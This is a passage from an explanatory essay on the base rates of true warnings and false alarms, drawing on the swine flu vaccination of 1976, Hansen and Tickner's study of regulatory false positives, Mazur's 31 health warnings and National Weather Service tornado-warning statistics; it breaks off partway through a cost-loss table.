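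President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to produce vaccine for the whole population. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials who considered this thought distribution would then take too long. In the 1957 epidemic, people had received only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. Two studies soon suggested the new virus was mild, but the programme went ahead. In one of them, a British study, researchers injected six volunteers with the virus, and four developed minor symptoms.

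Officials suspended the programme in December, when about 40 million of the country's 200 million people had received the vaccine. They had learned of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six of the patients had died. The disease affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, vaccinating 40 million people would cause roughly 160 to 400 extra cases.

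The epidemic never came. Vaccination does not explain its absence, because swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even in countries that had not vaccinated their people. Federal, state and local authorities had spent about $124 million on the programme. The more than 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost the government another $100 million.

Ford's decision may still have been reasonable. The 1968 epidemic had cost the United States an estimated $3.9 billion and the 1957 epidemic $7 billion. The table shows how likely an epidemic had to be for vaccination to be worthwhile, calculated by dividing the cost of the programme by these losses. It includes results for both the planned cost of the vaccine and what the government eventually paid.

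| Cost of the programme | Needed chance of an epidemic like 1968 | Needed chance of an epidemic like 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| $135 million, as planned | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| About $224 million, including the lawsuits | 5.7% | 3.2% |

These figures assume that vaccination would have prevented all the damage. If it had prevented only half, each percentage would double, and the highest would be about 11%. Experts who took the theories about influenza cycles seriously would probably have put the chance of an epidemic above 11%.

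However, the calculation compares vaccination only with doing nothing. Stockpiling the vaccine would have kept some of the benefit and spared people the side effects if no epidemic came. Hansen and Tickner conclude that officials should have been more open to dissent, but that the decision was not obviously wrong given what scientists knew then.

### Saccharin, irradiated food and maize

In 1977 the United States began requiring a warning label on foods containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists later concluded that the mechanism that causes this cancer in rats does not operate in humans. Nobody could have known this in 1977, so the label was defensible at the time.

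Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria. In 1963 American regulators approved it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon. They withdrew the approval for bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and approved no new uses until the 1980s. In 1981 a World Health Organization review found that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe. Hansen and Tickner accept this as a false positive for consumers only, because they could not rule out risks to workers in irradiation plants.

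Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, devastated American maize in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return the next year and decided that farmers should plant more maize to make up for the losses. The blight returned but was much less destructive, probably because the weather had changed. It is a strange example of a risk that did not exist, since the department was wrong only about the severity.

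The maize and swine flu cases were responses to natural threats and did not restrict any product or technology. Only the other two cases, saccharin and food irradiation, would be relevant to critics who mainly fear that precaution will hold back innovation.

Hansen and Tickner play down the harm from these mistakes. They suggest that governments can correct needless regulation quickly, and that all four cases stimulated research or innovation. Swine flu, for example, led to a national system for tracking disease. But the saccharin label lasted until 2000, and the freeze on new uses of irradiation was also long. Research that follows a mistake is a benefit only to the extent that scientists would otherwise have done something less useful.

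For irradiation, the size of the loss is disputed. The Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiation's benefits would be more than twice its costs. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene on farms and in factories could prevent much of the same food poisoning, but they do not compare the costs.

### What four out of 88 measures

Four out of 88 is about 5%, but that figure depends on several choices about what to count. The alternatives below all use Hansen and Tickner's own verdicts.

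| Method | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their definition, all cases | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Leave out the undecided cases | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Compare false positives only with real risks | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| Count unregulated alarms as false | 15 | 88 | 17% |
| Count unregulated alarms as false and leave out undecided cases | 15 | 56 | 27% |
| Count both unregulated and undecided cases as false | 47 | 88 | 53% |

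The figures in the last three rows are too high, because the Dalkon Shield shows that some unregulated alarms were correct. The 53% is an extreme case that assumes every undecided hazard will turn out harmless. But the undecided group is eight times as large as the group of four accepted false positives, so its outcomes matter much more than any argument about those four.

The appropriate row depends on the question. Someone studying how regulators behave has good reason to leave out the MMR scare, because regulators did not act on it, but someone who wants to know how far to trust a new health warning should include it.

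These figures all describe allegations. They don't give the share of precautionary rules that were needless, because nobody in this study listed the rules. Suppose a government has made 2,000 precautionary rules and critics have identified four needless ones. The error rate is 0.2% if those four are the only needless rules, but 20% if there are 400 and critics noticed only the four most famous. Hansen and colleagues would have found the same four false positives in either case.

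Readers have nevertheless treated the result as a base rate. The online magazine Irish Environment, reviewing the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, concluded from it that false alarms are rare. The study does show that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. They included PCBs and second-hand smoke, so claims in such books that a risk was imaginary are worth checking.

Hansen and Tickner suggest that some companies deliberately spread claims of over-regulation, and cite leaked documents about efforts to recruit friendly scientists. That could explain why so many weak allegations circulated, but it isn't evidence of how many needless rules critics overlooked.

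The comparison with false negatives has a similar problem, because the two kinds of error were collected differently. The agency's editors went looking for failures to act and included roughly thirty in its two volumes, whereas Hansen and colleagues only tested other people's allegations and found four needless actions. A fair comparison would require searching for both kinds of error in the same way, with the same standard of proof.

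The search also covered only health and the environment. In a conference talk, Wiener (2014) asked whether America's highly precautionary policy on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction might have been a false positive. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of a warning about weapons that turned out not to exist. If the invasion counts as a precaution, it cost far more than the four accepted cases combined.

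Hansen and colleagues go further and conclude that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle in future. That conclusion does not follow, even if regulators made very few mistakes in the past. Hansen and Tickner explain that regulators have usually been slow to act, partly because courts and cost-benefit rules require strong evidence. Regulators who wait for strong evidence will make few needless rules. Under the precautionary principle, they would act on weaker evidence, so their error rate would probably rise.

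Suppose scientists suspect 100 products, of which 20 are harmful. Regulators who insist on strong evidence might ban 10 harmful products and 1 harmless one, so 9% of their bans would be needless. Regulators who accept weaker evidence might ban 18 harmful products and 24 harmless ones, so 57% of their bans would be needless. The second policy could still be better if the eight extra harms it prevents are serious enough. But nobody could have predicted the 57% from the first policy's record.

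### Cox's criticism and the reply

Hansen and colleagues may also have been too quick to call a risk real. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) thought measuring how often precaution goes wrong was an excellent idea, but objected that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm.

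Regulators often deliberately assume the worst when estimating a danger, and Cox objects that the researchers treated these assumptions as true values. By his account, they took an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risks of dioxin were real. Their other reasons for calling a risk real included the lack of a known safe level of exposure and a company's contamination of its own product. He says they also treated statistical associations, some of them ambiguous, as proven causes. Criteria like these could make even a non-existent risk look real, which might explain why the study found so few false positives.

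The full list contains entries that support this complaint. One of the listed real risks is the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally consider safe in normal amounts. Another is homocysteine, an amino acid found at higher levels in the blood of people with heart disease. In large trials, vitamins lowered homocysteine but did not reduce heart attacks, so it may be a sign of the disease rather than a cause. It is also unclear what regulation this case involved. But Cox's objection is weak for the ozone layer and PCBs, where the evidence of harm is strong.

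Accepting Cox's argument would not necessarily add false positives, because a risk that nobody has demonstrated may still exist. Most of the disputed cases would instead move to the undecided group. If half of the 28 real risks moved there, 14 would be left, and false positives would make up 4 of the 18 decided cases, or 22% instead of 13%. The original figure of 4 in 88 would not change, so we can learn little from it about cases where the evidence is poor.

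Hansen and colleagues published a reply in the same issue of the journal. In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that their method involves some subjective judgment and that others might classify some cases differently. They say they tried to make their reasoning clear enough for others to repeat, and they refer readers to Hansen's 2004 master's thesis for the details of each case. They remain confident in the main result because they examined so many cases. A large number of cases helps if the mistakes are random, but not if the criteria are too loose, because then the errors all point in the same direction.

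Cancer researchers had a similar argument soon afterwards. In 2008 Boffetta and colleagues claimed that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, was especially likely to produce false positives. In *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives*, other researchers objected that the claim rested on few examples and ignored the false negatives that can arise in the same way.

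### Precautions that create other risks

A rule can be harmful even when the risk it addresses is real. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because regulation and inaction both create risks and the principle therefore forbids both. He thinks people overlook this because they focus on one danger at a time. The MMR scare fits his description. Withdrawing the vaccine would have looked cautious to someone thinking only about autism, but it would have increased the risk of measles.

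Critics of regulation often cite such trade-offs, so Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008) examined them separately in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*. They found that only a small number of the alleged cases were genuine. Sometimes the second risk did not exist. In many other cases, regulators could have foreseen it and avoided it by choosing a safer alternative. They concluded that trade-offs, like false positives, were not a reasonable argument against precaution.

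John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, who had written an influential book on such trade-offs in 1995, disagreed with the study in a comment, *The precautionary principle and risk--risk tradeoffs* (2008). Hansen and Tickner responded in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective* (2008), and Graham and Wiener followed with a rejoinder, *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs* (2008).

Much depends on whether an avoidable trade-off counts as a trade-off. In the original paper, Hansen and colleagues discuss air bags in cars. Early passenger air bags saved many adults but killed some small children sitting in front of them. Putting children in the back seat would have prevented most of these deaths. That lesson is useful for designing the next rule, but an estimate of what the existing rule did should still include the deaths.

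Trade-offs also make a tally of false positives an incomplete measure of bad regulation. The tally includes a label on a harmless sweetener, which hurts hardly anyone, but omits a rule against a real but small danger, even if that rule causes a much larger one. To find out whether precaution does more harm than good, researchers would have to estimate the total effects of each rule, which is far more work than deciding whether the original risk was real.

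### Changes since 2013

The evidence in Hansen and Tickner's chapter ends in about 2011, and scientists have since learned more about several of the undecided cases. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, even in people who have used them for more than ten years. The brain-tumour warning now looks much more like a false alarm. Whether it was a regulatory false positive depends on the country. France introduced a regulation, a ban on mobile phone advertisements aimed at young children, while many other governments only gave advice.

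The evidence on Teflon has moved at least partly in the other direction. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA, a chemical long used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer in humans. Factory workers and people with contaminated drinking water had the most reason to worry. The finding does not mean that an ordinary non-stick pan is dangerous, so a scorer would have to decide whether the entry refers to warnings about PFOA exposure or about the pans.

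Breast implants are even harder to score. American regulators restricted silicone implants in 1992, when many people feared that they caused diseases of the immune system, and allowed them back in 2006 after large studies found little support for this. Doctors later discovered that implants with a textured surface can cause a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The original restriction could count as a false positive under Hansen and colleagues' definition, or as a case in which critics took too narrow a view of the risk.

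Some cases have become more heavily regulated without becoming much clearer. One of the 32 undecided cases is a scare about bisphenol A, a chemical then used in plastic baby bottles. The European Union banned it from most food packaging in 2024, while the American Food and Drug Administration still considered it safe at the levels found in food. Under Hansen and colleagues' rules, this disagreement between expert bodies would normally keep the case from counting as a false positive.

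## Mazur's 31 health warnings, judged a generation later

Hansen and colleagues began with accusations of false alarm, so their study could not show how often a new warning is right. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur instead took 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s and asked, with 30 to 50 years of hindsight, whether each had been correct. Another researcher had assembled the cases by 1977, when scientists had not yet settled many of them. The collection therefore contains both true and false warnings, and nobody had picked them to show that one kind is more common.

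*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank that published Mazur's book, opens with the problem Mazur wanted to solve. Someone reads about a new public health threat in the newspaper and wants to know how likely it is to be real.

### Where the cases came from

Edward Lawless published the original collection as *Technology and Social Shock* in 1977. His team identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had worried part of the public, and then chose 45 for detailed study. They meant the 45 to be representative but did not closely follow any particular selection rule. They left out routine transport accidents and factory fires, dangers at work such as mine disasters, and nearly everything to do with government security. They did include the deaths of thousands of sheep in 1968 near the Dugway testing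 ground in Utah, where the Army had been testing nerve gas.

Mazur kept 31 of these 45 cases, all health warnings raised between 1948 and 1971. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), Resources for the Future's announcement of a talk by Mazur, mentions asbestos, X-rays, oral contraceptives and radioactive waste storage. Other cases concerned nuclear weapons tests and drinking water fluoridation.

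The list of 200 episodes is close to a sampling frame, but the 45 were not a random sample of it. Lawless's team also knew how some of the cases had turned out. By 1962, for example, it was clear that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Many other cases were still open. Resources reports that Mazur used old cases because opinion on many of them had changed since Lawless wrote.

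Mazur argued that many warnings can be sorted into true and false because scientists reach a consensus on many hazards if they have enough time. They now broadly agree that CFCs destroy ozone, for instance, and research has not supported the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia. This was his answer to readers who might object that the sorting is just politics, since nearly all public alarms are controversial, opponents of a technology rate its risks higher than its supporters do, and experts can disagree honestly.

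### Eighteen true and thirteen false

According to Resources, Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid and 13 not, for a base rate of 58% and a false-alarm ratio of 42%.

The sample is very small, however. Suppose that a share *p* of all such warnings is true. A random sample of 31 will contain 31*p* true ones on average, and about 95% of such samples will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of that average. A count of 18 is therefore compatible with any *p* for which

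|18 − 31*p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(31*p*(1 − *p*))

Finding 18 true warnings among 31 is consistent with a real rate, *p*, of about 41% to 74%. A typical sample of 31 would have about 13 true warnings if the rate were 41% and about 23 if it were 74%, and in both cases 18 would be just within the range expected by chance. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 370 warnings, which is probably more than Lawless's team had on its whole list.

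The calculation also assumes that the cases were a random sample. If Lawless's team was twice as likely to select a true warning as a false one, the sample's ratio of 18 true to 13 false would imply a ratio of 9 to 13 among all the episodes, so 41% of the warnings would have been true. If the team was twice as likely to select a false one, the figure would be 73%. A fairly mild preference in either direction could therefore distort the result about as much as chance could.

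By leaving out workplace dangers, the team probably lowered the share of true warnings, because workers were the first victims in several of the best-established cases, including benzene and vinyl chloride. The team also favored episodes that alarmed the public, which could have raised or lowered the share.

Even with these doubts, the count is hard to reconcile with the view that health scares are nearly always groundless. If only 10% of the episodes had been true warnings, Lawless's team would have needed to be about 12 times as likely to choose a true one as a false one to get 18 true warnings out of 31. That is unlikely, because the team did not know how many of the cases would end.

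### What the true warnings had in common

Mazur also looked for signs at the start of a controversy that a reader could have used to decide which warnings to believe. He considered who first raised the alarm, what biases its main supporters had and how the media covered it.

The source of a warning was the best guide to whether it was true. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognized institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Fewer than half of the warnings from officials and advocates were therefore true, since the scientists' rate could not exceed 100%.

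Warnings that appeared on their own were also more likely to be true than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats. But Resources quotes Mazur as saying that warnings that sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to promote were "no more or less likely to be valid" than the rest.

The first two results have plausible explanations. Researchers usually have to satisfy colleagues and reviewers before they publish, while an official may have to announce a possible danger before anyone has studied it properly. During a run of scares, editors may print a story that they would have thought too weak in a quieter month.

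Mazur had false warnings as well as true ones, so he could estimate how much a trait changes the odds that a warning is true, which Clarke and Eddy could not. Suppose that 16 of the 31 warnings came from ordinary research and that 13 of these were true, compared with 5 of the other 15. These numbers are invented, but they agree with his totals and with the ratio of more than two to one. Then 72% of the true warnings and 23% of the false ones would have come from ordinary research, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3. In a field where only one warning in ten is true, learning that a new one came from ordinary research would raise its chance of being true from 10% to about 26%.

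Estimates for groups this small would be very rough. In the invented example, the 95% range is 57% to 93% for warnings from researchers and 15% to 58% for the others. Mazur also examined several traits, which made it more likely that one would appear to matter by luck. If scientists' warnings tended to come in quiet periods, the findings about source and timing may partly overlap.

The result on publicity is weaker still. If 70% of heavily promoted warnings were true and only 45% of the rest were, a study of 31 cases would miss the difference more often than not. All 31 warnings had also attracted enough coverage for Lawless's team to notice them, so Mazur could compare warnings that got a lot of attention with those that got less, but not with those that got none.

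### DDT

The most famous of the 31 warnings fits these traits badly. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson warned that the pesticide DDT was killing wildlife and might cause cancer in people. *Resources* calls this warning arguably the most important case in the political development of modern environmentalism. Carson wrote as a journalist and a citizen. She had some scientific training but, as Mazur pointed out, was not a researcher at a scientific institution.

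Carson's warning also came amid other health alarms. Her readers remembered the 1959 alarm over cranberries, which Mazur considers false, and the recent one over thalidomide, which was true. Someone relying on Mazur's two signs would have put *Silent Spring* among the warnings more likely to be wrong. *Resources* uses it to show that Mazur's message is less simple than it looks, which implies that he judged the warning valid.

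Counting Carson's warning as scientific because she relied on other people's published research would be a weak defense of the rule, since campaigners usually cite some research. If a citation were enough to move a warning into the better group, hardly any would be left in the other, and the trait would stop being useful.

The traits only shift the odds that a warning is true. If a third of advocates' warnings are true, as in the invented example, a reader who ignores them all will miss many real hazards. A one-in-three chance of serious harm is a good reason to investigate a chemical that farmers are spraying across whole countries.

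### Warnings that never reached the press

Lawless's team looked for episodes in the popular news, so warnings that appeared only in medical journals or inspectors' reports are missing. This search could easily have missed a British factory inspector's 1898 warning about asbestos. The publisher quotes a reviewer in the magazine Choice who noted that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that were "unheeded, unhyped, and later proved true".

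This gap matters little for the newspaper reader whom Resources describes, who also sees only what newspapers print, but it could matter a great deal for a regulator who receives warnings directly from scientists. Journalists may filter out the weakest claims, which would make the published ones more reliable than average, or they may ignore sound but dull research and print exciting but baseless claims. The 31 cases cannot show which happened more often.

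### Coding a case when the ending is known

Mazur had to know the outcomes to decide which warnings were true, but knowing them may have biased how he judged the traits. Some traits, such as whether a scientist was working in a conventional way, are a matter of judgment, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that knowing the outcome can affect such judgments.

The MMR vaccine scare shows how hindsight can change the way a warning is classified. Andrew Wakefield worked at a London teaching hospital and published in The Lancet, a leading medical journal. In 1998 a reader could reasonably have classed his warning as ordinary research from a recognized institution, and so as more likely to be true. Someone coding it today would remember that Wakefield advised parents against the combined vaccine at a press conference and had received money from lawyers preparing to sue its makers. They might well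 decide it was not ordinary research, and the case would then support Mazur's rule instead of contradicting it. But the payments did not become widely known until 2004, so they could not have helped a reader in 1998.

Raters who did not know the outcomes could avoid this problem by coding the traits from the first news reports alone. The traits also need to be tested on new cases, because Mazur found them in the same 31 warnings he used to show they worked. A reviewer in Environmental Science and Policy recommended using them as a guide until there is evidence against them, but that goes too far for a pattern from one small sample.

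### Have the verdicts lasted?

More than twenty years have passed since Mazur's book, and scientists have continued to study some of the hazards in it.

The verdict on DDT looks stronger now. The damage to birds was already well established, but the evidence on cancer in people was thinner. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as "possibly" carcinogenic to humans when Mazur was writing, and changed this to "probably" in 2015.

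The cranberry scare still looks like a false alarm, at least as a warning about cancer. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, the US health secretary announced that some of the crop contained aminotriazole, a weedkiller that had caused thyroid tumours in rats. In 2001 the International Agency for Research on Cancer decided that it could not classify the chemical as a cause of cancer in humans, because it seems to produce the rat tumours by disturbing thyroid hormones rather than by damaging DNA. However, the European Union withdrew its approval in 2016, partly over concern about the weedkiller's effects on hormones.

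The warning about fluoridation has become harder to judge. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre of water tend to have lower IQs. That concentration is about twice the level recommended for American tap water, and the program did not have enough evidence to say whether the recommended level affects IQ. Most critics in the 1950s feared illnesses rather than lower IQs, so even if scientists eventually found a small effect on intelligence at the recommended level, it would not be obvious that those critics had been right.

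### How far two judges agree

Hansen and Tickner name Mazur as a source for seven of their 88 alleged false alarms. This implies he had judged all seven false, as he did the cranberry warning. The table compares his implied verdicts with theirs.

| Warning | Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Conflict with "false alarm"? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Mace, a tear-gas spray | Unregulated alarm | No |
| Laundry detergents | Unregulated alarm | No |
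| Cranberries | Undecided | Partly |
| NTA, a detergent ingredient | Risk-risk trade-off | Partly |
| Taconite, an iron ore whose waste polluted Lake Superior | Too narrow a definition of risk | Partly |
| Mercury in fish | Real risk | Yes |
| Monosodium glutamate | Real risk | Yes |

Hansen and Tickner accepted none of the seven as a regulatory false positive. This is partly because their definition requires a regulator to have acted, so they might well agree with Mazur that the alarms over Mace and laundry detergents were groundless. But the two studies contradict each other on mercury and monosodium glutamate.

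The contradiction over mercury may come from a difference in the question being asked rather than in the evidence. American authorities still advise pregnant women not to eat swordfish because of its mercury, so mercury in some fish is a real hazard for some people. But a warning that ordinary helpings of tuna were poisoning the public could have been false.

Mazur probably has the better case on monosodium glutamate, since most food regulators agree with him, but even this is not quite settled. In 2017 the European Food Safety Authority set a limit on daily glutamate intake and found that some people who eat a lot of glutamates may exceed the amounts linked to headaches.

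If Hansen and Tickner are right about both cases, Mazur's count becomes 20 true warnings out of 31, or 65%. If taconite and NTA were also real hazards, it becomes 22, or 71%. Both figures are within the sampling error for 31 cases, so the disagreement over these seven warnings adds no more uncertainty than the small sample does.

However, this comparison could only have raised the figure. Hansen and Tickner collected alleged false alarms, so they reviewed warnings that Mazur had rejected but hardly any of the 18 he had accepted. A second judge as sceptical as Cox might have rejected several of those 18. A proper test of agreement would have both judges assess all 31 cases.

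The two studies also treat doubt differently. Mazur sorted all 31 warnings into two groups, of 18 and 13, and left none undecided. Hansen and Tickner left 32 of their 88 cases undecided, including electromagnetic fields, although Mazur uses the warning about power-line fields as an example of a claim that research does not support. If a second judge left a third of Mazur's warnings undecided, about 20 would remain, and the percentage would depend heavily on which ones they were.

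### Other times and other kinds of warning

The 58% figure comes from a period when manufacturers could sell many products with little safety testing. American law on new drugs became much stricter only in 1962, after thalidomide, and the country had no general law on industrial chemicals until 1976. Serious hazards were probably easier to find in those years, so a larger share of warnings may have been true then than now. Chemists can also now detect much smaller traces of a substance in food or blood, which gives people more chances to worry about harmless amounts.

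The signs of a true warning may also have changed. Universities now have press offices that promote their researchers' findings, and many advocacy groups employ scientists or pay for studies, so a reader today would find it harder to tell whether a warning came from ordinary research or from a campaign.

The figure is even less useful for warnings about other subjects. A health warning could count as valid in Mazur's study if the threat was real, even if it harmed far fewer people than the first headlines suggested. Baldwin's prediction that the next war would destroy European civilization had to meet a much harder test. Health warnings are also unusually easy to check, because scientists can give a chemical to animals and compare people who were exposed to it with people who were not. Nobody can do that with a forecast of war or worldwide famine, which usually rests on a different kind of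 evidence.

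## Tornado warnings and drug-safety signals, where every warning is recorded

Mazur had just 31 warnings, so he could estimate the share that came true only very roughly. The US National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to its director, Graham (2026), in *From Vision to Value*. That is about 31 every four days. The service records every warning and checks what happened, so we know that roughly three in ten come true.

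### How the Weather Service checks a warning

Forecasters at 122 local offices issue a tornado warning when somebody sees a tornado or radar suggests one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025) explains. Each warning has a start time, an end time and, since October 2007, an outlined area along the storm's likely path. Before then, warnings covered whole counties.

Afterwards, staff compare the warning with reports from weather spotters and surveys of storm damage, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a dataset from NOAA, the service's parent agency. They count the warning as verified if a tornado occurred inside the area before the warning expired, and as a false alarm otherwise. Few people watch a tornado from beginning to end, so staff estimate its timing from radar.

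The official measures appear in an evaluation for the Commerce Department by Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. They include the false-alarm ratio and the *probability of detection*, the share of tornadoes covered by a warning. A tornado can count as partly detected. The Weather Service divides each tornado into one-minute segments, finds the percentage that a warning covered, and averages these percentages over all tornadoes. In December 2022 a tornado near Dallas stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and forecasters issued the warning 7 minutes after it touched down, so it counts as a little over half a detection.

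Under the rules before October 2007, the Dallas tornado would have counted as fully detected. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) show that this could be misleading, because a system that identified every tornado only after it had formed would have scored 100%. They separated tornadoes by when the warning came so they could compare 31 years on the same terms.

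| Year | Warned before the tornado formed | Warned while it was on the ground | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1996 | 51% | 8% | 41% |
| 2006 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

Forecasters became much better at detecting tornadoes in the 1990s, probably because of a new radar network, but detection fell sharply after 2011. The false-alarm ratio has changed less. It was 76% in fiscal year 2003 (National Weather Service, *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget*) and 79% in 2006 (National Weather Service, *NOAA's NWS National Performance Measures*). Smith (2024), a critic of the service, quotes an average of 69.4% for 2016 to 2020 in *The Tornado Warning Mess*.

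The government's current targets for tornado warnings are a false-alarm ratio of at most 71% and a probability of detection of at least 72%. The National Weather Service can therefore meet the false-alarm target even if seven out of ten of its warnings are false. Bewley and colleagues found that it met that target in 9 of the 12 years to 2022 but had not met the detection target since 2011. In some years, detection was only 57% or 58%, according to NOAA.

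These averages hide a lot of variation. Most tornadoes are weak, and forecasters miss those more often. For many years after 2000, they gave advance warning of about 90% of tornadoes in the fourth of the six strength grades, compared with 60–70% in the two weakest. The false-alarm ratio also differs between local offices, even where tornadoes are about equally common, so the national figure can be a poor guide to a warning in a particular town. Some false alarms may have been tornadoes that crossed empty land at night, where nobody saw them and there was nothing to damage.

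### Choosing how often to be wrong

After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in spring 2011, official reviews called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters responded by demanding stronger evidence before they issued a warning. This reduced false alarms, but more tornadoes struck without a warning. The fall in detection after 2011 therefore does not seem to mean that forecasters became less skilful.

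Their reasoning comes from *signal detection theory*, which separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they require before acting. Suppose a forecaster scores every suspicious storm by the strength of the evidence for a tornado and issues a warning when the score exceeds a threshold. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to score higher, but their scores overlap with those of other storms. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but increases missed tornadoes, and no threshold can eliminate both.

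Brooks and Correia assume that one suspicious storm in ten produces a tornado, and that the scores of storms with and without tornadoes follow bell curves with the same spread. They estimate that the two groups' average scores were roughly 1 to 1.35 standard deviations apart in 2008–2011. The table uses a distance of 1.2 and shows the calculated results for 1,000 suspicious storms, 100 of which produce a tornado.

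| Evidence required | True warnings | False alarms | Missed tornadoes | Probability of detection | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 88 | 450 | 12 | 88% | 84% |
| Moderate | 67 | 201 | 33 | 67% | 75% |
| More | 50 | 104 | 50 | 50% | 68% |
| A great deal | 21 | 20 | 79 | 21% | 49% |

The second row is close to the service's record just before 2012, and the third is close to its record a few years later. Between the two, detection fell by 17 percentage points and the false-alarm ratio by only 7. This agrees with Brooks and Correia's estimate that detection changes about twice as much as the false-alarm ratio in this range.

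The forecaster is equally skilful in all four rows, but the share of warnings that come true ranges from 16% to 51%. A base rate therefore depends partly on how much evidence people require before they give a warning. If one group's warnings come true half the time and another's only a sixth of the time, the second group may just warn on weaker evidence. To compare their skill, we would also need to know how many disasters each group missed.

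Officials have changed their minds about whether missed tornadoes or false alarms are worse. When the false-alarm ratio missed its target in 2005, the National Weather Service explained that better detection brought more false alarms, and that emergency managers and the media had called these "tolerable" in exchange for more detections and earlier warnings. After the Joplin tornado, the priority was to reduce false alarms. Choosing the best warning threshold requires an estimate of how much harm each error does, but Brooks and Correia knew of no research that provided one.

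### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

False alarms may lead people to stop responding to warnings. Simmons and Sutter tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) by comparing American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation rise in the local ratio (a typical difference between areas) increased expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

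The effect was similar when the study measured the ratio over different areas and periods, so it is unlikely to depend on one definition of the ratio. But the study did not track what people did when they heard a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways its data did not capture.

Studies that ask people about their behaviour give a less worrying picture. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes a 2015 literature review that found little sign of a "cry wolf" effect in much of the research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods. It also describes a 2019 survey by Lim, Liu and Egnoto of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, who were very bad at estimating how often their local warnings were false. People in places with many false alarms were among the most likely to take shelter. However, people may exaggerate how sensibly they behave, and surveys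 exclude anyone who ignored a warning and died.

An online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues avoided the problem of self-reporting by giving participants points to spend on protection over ten simulated seasons. People whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less on protection than people with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, even when the forecast was for a safe season, because they no longer trusted it.

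The reason for a false alarm probably affects how people respond to the next warning. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, a dam-failure siren gave eight false alarms in four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drives to the evacuation site every time, but "nobody's coming up". Those alarms came from mistakes and faulty equipment, while a false tornado warning usually accompanies a real and frightening storm. Mackie writes in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London, that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false.

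So false alarms probably do some harm, but it is unclear how much. The Weather Service cannot measure the harm from its own records, because it has no data on how the public responds to its warnings. Simmons and Sutter found that the harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings, and they concluded that the service could not save lives by accepting more of one error to reduce the other. If they are right, the change after 2011 may have had little effect on the number of deaths.

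### When a warning is worth heeding

Someone who receives a warning must decide whether to protect against a harm that may or may not happen. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *C* the cost of protection, *L* the loss that protection prevents if the harm happens, and *R* any loss that the harm causes even with protection.

| | Harm comes | No harm comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect** | C + R | C |
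| **Do nothing** | L + R | 0 |

The average cost of protecting is C + *p*R, because the person pays C either way. The average cost of doing nothing is *p*L + *p*R. The term *p*R appears in both and cancels out, so protecting is cheaper on average when

C < *p*L, or equivalently *p* > C / L

This *cost-loss rule* is the one used earlier for regulators, with L in place of H.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of tornado warnings come true. An electricity company can pay $5,000 to put repair crews on standby during a warning, which saves $100,000 if a tornado touches down in the area. A factory in the same area can stop its production line for $20,000, which would prevent $2 million in losses if the tornado hit the building. A tornado that touches down in the warned area has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting the factory.

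| | Electricity company | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of protection (C) | $5,000 | $20,000 |
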